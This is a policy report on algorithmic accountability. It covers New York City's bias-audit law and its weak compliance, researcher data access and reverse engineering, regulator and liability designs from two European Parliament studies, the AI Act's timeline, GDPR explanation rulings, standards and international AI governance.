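The best evidence on compulsory bias audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers there may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. For each sex, ethnicity and combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't ban tools with low ratios, although other discrimination law still applies.

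For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes searching for each employer's documents across a sample of 391 employers. After checking what the students found and contacting the companies, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

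The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and some may send their notices by email. Most importantly, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and two companies could use the same software but only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not those that don't.

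Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8, the 80% rule of thumb. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because employers have a reason to hide bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market would fall below 0.8. The fine for one violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while publishing a low ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim.

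Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they knew of up to November 2024. Many had gaps in their demographic data, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could fall below 0.8 once missing data are taken into account. They also criticise auditors for pooling data in ways that readers can't follow, and for using measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

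Enforcement was also poor. In a December 2025 audit, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises, the state comptroller called it "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the compliance reviews. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

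The law may work better in future. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. However, employers can still decide for themselves that their tools are out of scope.

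### Access without the operator's permission

Researchers outside a company usually have neither its data nor its algorithms. Castelluccia and Le Métayer propose giving them access, under strict confidentiality, to private data of public interest. They also cite a more radical idea from Hetan Shah, under which companies would have perhaps five years of exclusive use of the data they gather. The data would then pass to a national charity, which would give certified researchers access.

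The Digital Services Act puts part of this into law. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines. A national regulator vets the applicants, and the project must concern risks to society or the measures companies take against them. Researchers can also claim access to data already public on a platform, but they have no similar right to study a bank's lending model. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

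The alternative is reverse engineering, working out how a system behaves by testing it or taking it apart. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive permits this for products available to the public but lets companies forbid it by contract, and a line in the terms of use may be enough to do so. Castelluccia and Le Métayer want the law to state plainly that neither trade secrets nor other intellectual property can prevent reverse engineering to explain a system or detect bias. Koene and his co-authors would protect people who breach copyright or terms of service in the public interest. The data access rules make such protection less necessary for research on large platforms, but they don't help a journalist who sends test applications to a lender.

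### Journalists, whistleblowers and the public

Koene's group proposes giving journalists who investigate algorithms computing power and access to technical experts, and suggests scholarships to train more such journalists. Publishing how a system works can help people cheat it, so the group favours coordinated, fact-checked projects like the one behind the Panama Papers. The Amsterdam investigation was similar, although it relied on a city willing to open its files.

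Some systems are hard to expose from outside. Uber used an algorithm to identify and evade regulators, and an ordinary customer testing the app would probably not have noticed. The *New York Times* learned of the practice from current and former employees and the documents they provided.

For this reason Koene and his co-authors wanted the EU's planned whistleblower directive to cover any violation of human rights. The directive that legislators adopted later in 2019 covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as consumer and data protection. The AI Act adds breaches of its own rules. The directive protects workers who follow its procedures, even if they reveal trade secrets, but it doesn't protect a journalist who breaks a website's terms to test its algorithm.

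Both studies also recommend educating the public, and the Inria study recommends training developers in fairness and explanation. Koene's group suggests teaching people about the role of data and optimisation goals, and giving them short, standard notices modelled on food labels, but admits that privacy notices are a discouraging precedent. New York's experience is also discouraging. According to *Null Compliance*, the students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report. Only 31% of the documents they identified as possible audit reports were genuine, and no report explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

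### Assessment as paperwork

The most obvious objection to all these assessments is that the organisation under scrutiny writes them. It can define the system narrowly and choose a favourable test. Koene's group recognises that authorities may treat an AIA as a formality, and relies on outside researchers and the right of challenge to prevent this.

New York's results support the Koene procedure's rule that an authority that exempts a system must publish the decision, which anyone can then contest. Local Law 144 has no such step, so nobody can tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, quotes the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, who calls the law "absolutely toothless" and blames the discretion it gives employers.

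Another reply is to require more of the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access, or what evidence to collect. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would add reviews of governance and risk to the statistical test. Its authors carry out such audits, so they have an interest in longer ones. A longer audit could still catch problems that impact ratios miss, but it would not help if the client could withhold the report.

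Koene and his co-authors fear that in-house auditors will adopt their clients' interests, and that outside researchers and affected communities will end up doing audit work for nothing. They suggest an independent, publicly funded oversight body, like an inspector general's office, that would support the research and could pay external auditors. Under Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the company under audit hires the auditor.

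## Regulators, legal liability and international coordination

A publicly funded body that supports researchers and pays auditors would still have no power over a private bank. The two STOA studies differ on who should have legal authority to inspect the bank's model and penalise the bank if the model breaks the law.

### One regulator or many

Castelluccia and Le Métayer warn that hasty legislation could create more problems than it solves, because the technology changes so quickly. They argue that new laws should come only after lawmakers understand the issues, the public has debated them and existing law has proved insufficient. They accept that some legal gaps, such as unclear liability for autonomous cars, may already justify new laws.

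Their STOA study favours separate accreditation, certification and oversight bodies for each sector, since medicine and banking have different risks and traditions. The bodies could share a pool of experts, because a hospital and a bank may use similar techniques. Oversight agencies would have access to source code and training data, and could sanction operators, as data protection authorities already can. Separate ethics committees would work across sectors, holding debates and publishing recommendations. This division makes sense, because a committee should be free to question the settled rules that an agency has to apply when it issues fines.

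The European Parliamentary Research Service study sets out in detail the American lawyer Andrew Tutt's 2017 argument for a single agency. The same learning method can drive a car or fly a plane, so separate regulators would have to learn the same lessons and compete for the same experts. Buyers can't easily judge an opaque system. When it causes harm, it is hard to trace responsibility to a person, so lawsuits and bad publicity correct mistakes too slowly. Some failures, for example in a power grid, could also be too serious to correct afterwards.

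Tutt's model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. Trials can show that a drug works even if nobody can explain why. Bayer, for example, sold aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Similarly, a developer would run studies to prove that its algorithm meets a performance standard. The agency could approve the algorithm for certain uses only, and penalise anyone who marketed it for others. Unlike pills, however, some algorithms keep changing after approval as they learn in use, and Koene and his co-authors acknowledge that the method may not suit them.

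Koene's group also points out that most algorithms are parts of larger systems. Safety tests for vacuum cleaners cover electric shocks and dust, but a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and an internet connection also needs a check on whether pictures of someone's home can leak. An algorithm specialist could test the image processing, but the product regulator understands the rest of the machine. The group therefore proposes a specialist body that would advise existing regulators rather than replace them.

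### Why the market is not enough

Koene and his co-authors considered several alternatives to state regulation. Customers could in theory abandon companies with unfair systems, but most people don't know how algorithms affect them, and years of privacy scandals had not changed their habits much. The largest services also have the most data, which makes it hard for a fairer competitor to catch up. Business customers have more influence, but they usually act to protect their own brands. Unilever and Procter & Gamble, for example, put pressure on Google and Facebook after their advertisements appeared beside racist and extremist content.

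Companies regulate themselves when journalists or governments are watching. A data broker that sells only to other companies has little public reputation to lose, so it has less reason to regulate itself. Codes of conduct for programmers are weak because, unlike doctors, programmers don't need a licence to practise. The study cites the Online Privacy Alliance of the 1990s, whose guidelines let companies continue to collect sensitive data.

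In co-regulation, the state sets the aims and industry works out the details. The group thinks this can reduce the staff and expertise a regulator needs, but reports critics' warning that companies may use their inside knowledge to obtain weak standards. It concludes that co-regulation suits only cases that do not involve fundamental rights or major political choices. EU legislators later relied on co-regulation for systems that affect fundamental rights.

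### The proposed regulator's powers

The Koene study gives its proposed regulator six main tasks:

1. Maintain a "threat matrix" that sets the level of oversight for each system. The factors include its effect on human rights, the scale of use, whether the consequences are reversible, and how well people can verify and explain its behaviour.
2. Coordinate with existing regulators on how current laws apply.
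3. Work with standards bodies, industry and civil society to choose the standards for certification, which could be compulsory for some systems.
4. Offer a contact point for people who want compensation but don't know the legal procedures.
5. Audit the algorithmic impact assessments of the highest-impact systems, and approve or reject the proposed use.
6. Investigate suspected violations of rights, both in single decisions and in statistical patterns.

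The fifth task amounts to the advance approval Tutt proposed, but for a small class of systems. Private companies could submit these assessments in confidence, so the public would see less of them than of assessments for government systems. The list doesn't mention fines, which Castelluccia and Le Métayer consider essential.

### Strict liability and certificates

Someone who claims compensation normally has to prove that another person was at fault, which is difficult if she can't inspect the system that harmed her. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove fault. Koene and his co-authors give the example of a person refused insurance, who would need to show only that the refusal harmed her. But they add that the insurer could defend itself by proving that it had valid grounds, which makes this a reversed burden of proof rather than strict liability. Under true strict liability,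 an insurer would have to compensate even people it had been right to refuse.

The group ties liability to the severity of the harm a system could cause. Systems that could cause severe, irreversible harm would need an impact assessment. Providers of systems with medium, irreversible effects would have to accept strict liability, but could reduce it by having the system certified. The group suggests that providers of low-risk systems could accept greater liability in exchange for lighter transparency and assessment duties. It doesn't say how much certification would reduce liability, or where medium severity begins.

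The study also describes a fuller version of the idea, from the American lawyer Matthew Scherer. Suppose an insurer's system confuses a homeowner's address with one on a flood plain and refuses to cover her house. Before she can find another insurer, a fire causes €60,000 of damage. One company designed the system and another supplied the faulty address data.

If the system is uncertified, the homeowner has to prove that the wrongful refusal caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless. Liability is also "joint and several", so she can recover the full €60,000 from any one of the liable companies, even if another, such as the designer, is bankrupt.

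If the system is certified, the claimant can get compensation only by proving negligence, for example that the designer ignored tests in which the system mixed up addresses. If she succeeds, the court divides responsibility among the companies, and the certifying agency publishes a report on the failure, as air accident investigators do.

The scheme gives developers a strong reason to seek certification. It also shifts losses caused by unforeseen errors from companies to the people harmed, who had no say in whether the system was certified. This shift would be easier to defend if certification came with a compensation fund, which the Koene study doesn't propose.

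### What the AI Act chose

The AI Act of 2024 is a single law enforced by many regulators. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and CV-sorting software, are subject to the strictest duties. Some other systems, such as chatbots, have transparency duties, and the rest have almost none.

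These levels resemble the Koene study's threat matrix, but the act classifies systems mainly by their use. Under the matrix, oversight would also depend on how explainable a system is, so two credit models could face different levels of it. The act also has a narrower scope than either study, since it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as a hand-written table of credit points.

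National authorities enforce most of the act, largely by sector, as Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted. Financial supervisors will normally check banks' credit models, while data protection authorities or similar bodies will oversee systems for police and courts. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and a board of national representatives coordinates the rest. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

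Authorities can demand the documentation and training data of a high-risk system, but they can demand its source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Koene's group would probably support this, since it wanted inspectors to decide what they needed before asking for code. But there is no general approval before sale of the kind Tutt proposed, and most providers of the listed high-risk uses will assess their own compliance.

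Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates after that year's amendment:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
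| 2 December 2026 | A ban on tools that generate non-consensual sexual images; duties to mark AI-generated content, for some generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The original dates for the last two were August 2026 and August 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and that the EU gained time without fixing excessive demands on high-risk systems. The need to amend the act before its central rules apply seems to support the Inria warning about haste, although legislators debated it for three years. One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready, so the act might have needed better preparation rather than more debate.

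### The right to an explanation after 2019

While legislators worked on the AI Act, judges settled much of the dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the GDPR's protections by buying its scores from another company and having a clerk confirm the result.

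The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case of February 2025 concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the court held that the GDPR's right of access entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. Sending a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome may be sufficient.

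This is close to the local explanation that Castelluccia and Le Métayer recommended for people affected by a decision. The court also took a similar approach to secrecy, requiring a company that relies on a trade secret to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. But the ruling doesn't solve the problem of overlapping reasons for a refusal. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that changing either of two factors alone would have made no difference, and she still wouldn't know why it refused her.

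Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even when a human makes the decision based on the system's output. It covers most, but not all, of the listed high-risk uses, and only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already grants the same right. The rules classifying those uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so people probably can't rely on the article before then.

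Neither right goes as far as the "right to reasonable inferences", which Koene and his co-authors credit to Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky, although Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt devised it. Under this proposal, before drawing sensitive conclusions about people, a company would have to show why the data were relevant, why it needed the conclusion, and that its method was statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable conclusion. A refused borrower can now learn more about how a bank assessed her, but EU law gives her no general right to demand that justification in advance.

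### Liability law in December 2026

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a special liability law for AI, the AI Liability Directive. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

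The new Product Liability Directive became law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

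The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. If faulty software makes a robot vacuum cleaner overheat and burn down a house, the owner can claim under the directive. The homeowner whom the insurer refused can't, because the software did not cause the fire and her loss is the missing insurance payment. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it excludes most of the decisions that raised concern in the two studies.

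She might have a claim under national law or the GDPR. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial and non-financial harm caused by a company's breach of the regulation. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible for the harm. This resembles the reversed burden of proof in the Koene study, except that the claimant must first prove a breach.

EU legislators adopted only part of the link between certification and liability. A certificate doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. But if the product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes it was defective. This presumption gives companies a reason to comply.

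### Were the standards on time?

Certification requires a standard. In spring 2019, Koene and his co-authors forecast that the first international standards on algorithmic transparency and accountability would take 1.5 to 4 years, which would put their publication between late 2020 and spring 2023.

| Standard | Subject | Published | Time since April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | March 2022 | 2 years 11 months |
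| ISO/IEC 38507 | Governance of organisations that use AI | April 2022 | 3 years |
| IEEE 7003 | Algorithmic bias | January 2025 | 5 years 9 months |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Summer 2026 | More than 7 years |

The forecast was right about the first standards but too optimistic if readers took it to cover bias, even though Koene was well placed to judge. He chaired the group that wrote the bias standard at IEEE, an international engineering association. The group's more specific expectation, that IEEE would finish the first standard in its ethics series in late 2019, was wrong by several months.

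IEEE 7001 partly solves the problem of the Koene study's broad definition of transparency by setting graded, testable levels for different audiences, such as users and accident investigators. A contract can then specify a level instead of asking for "transparency". IEEE 7003 describes how to look for and document bias but leaves the choice of fairness measure to the organisation.

Neither standard gives a company the legal advantage that a harmonised European standard does. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write harmonised standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament timeline. The Koene study reported that international standards take three to five years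 on average, so a deadline of under two years was unrealistic from the start.

EN 18286, which covers how a provider manages quality, came out in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced on 19 October that the EU's Official Journal had listed the standard, which gives it legal effect. The other standards the Commission requested were still in development that month.

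Besides causing delay, the method raises the objection that Koene's group made to co-regulation. Private standards bodies are working out what a law on fundamental rights requires in practice, and companies have the most staff and money to take part in them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

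### A global forum

Koene and his co-authors worried that countries competing to lead in AI would neglect transparency, and that foreign governments would treat European rules as protectionism. They recommended a permanent Algorithm Governance Forum, in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society would exchange expertise and good practice. They thought the EU could lead the forum, because countries such as Brazil had modelled privacy laws on the GDPR.

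In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Like the forum, the Dialogue is meant for discussion. The Dialogue and the panel deal only with non-military AI, are not led by the EU, and cannot investigate companies or bind governments.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. The treaty requires governments that ratify it to assess the risks of AI systems and to provide remedies for violations of human rights. A conference of the parties will discuss how well they apply it. The treaty is stronger than the proposed forum, but governments have considerable freedom in how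 they apply it to private companies, so a country could ratify it and still regulate its banks lightly.

The group also wanted the EU to protect regulators' access to algorithms when negotiating trade agreements, after Japan and the United States proposed limits on such access at the World Trade Organization. The United States dropped its support for these limits in 2023, and the text negotiators settled in 2024 contains no clause on source code. But the EU's own 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom restricts demands for source code, with exceptions for courts and some regulators.

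### Evidence of influence

The clearest documented influence is on a resolution that the European Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020, which asked the Commission to propose a law on the ethics of AI. Its opening list of background documents includes the Koene study and four other STOA publications, but not the Inria study. The resolution asked for a supervisory authority in each member state and a European certificate of ethical compliance. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote that it had taken the resolution into account.

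The Koene study's inclusion in a background list connects it only loosely to the AI Act. The list shows that the drafters knew of the study, but not which ideas they took from it. The study's two most distinctive proposals, a single specialist regulator and lower liability for certified systems, didn't become EU law.

The AI Act's risk levels are even weaker evidence of the studies' influence. Koene's group described risk-based regulation as common in the literature. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-level scheme in October 2019, and the European Commission mentioned it in its 2020 white paper on AI. The act's conformity checks and harmonised standards come from older EU product safety law. The Court of Justice's rulings on explanations also resemble the Inria study's recommendations, but the court based its rulings on the text and purpose of the GDPR.
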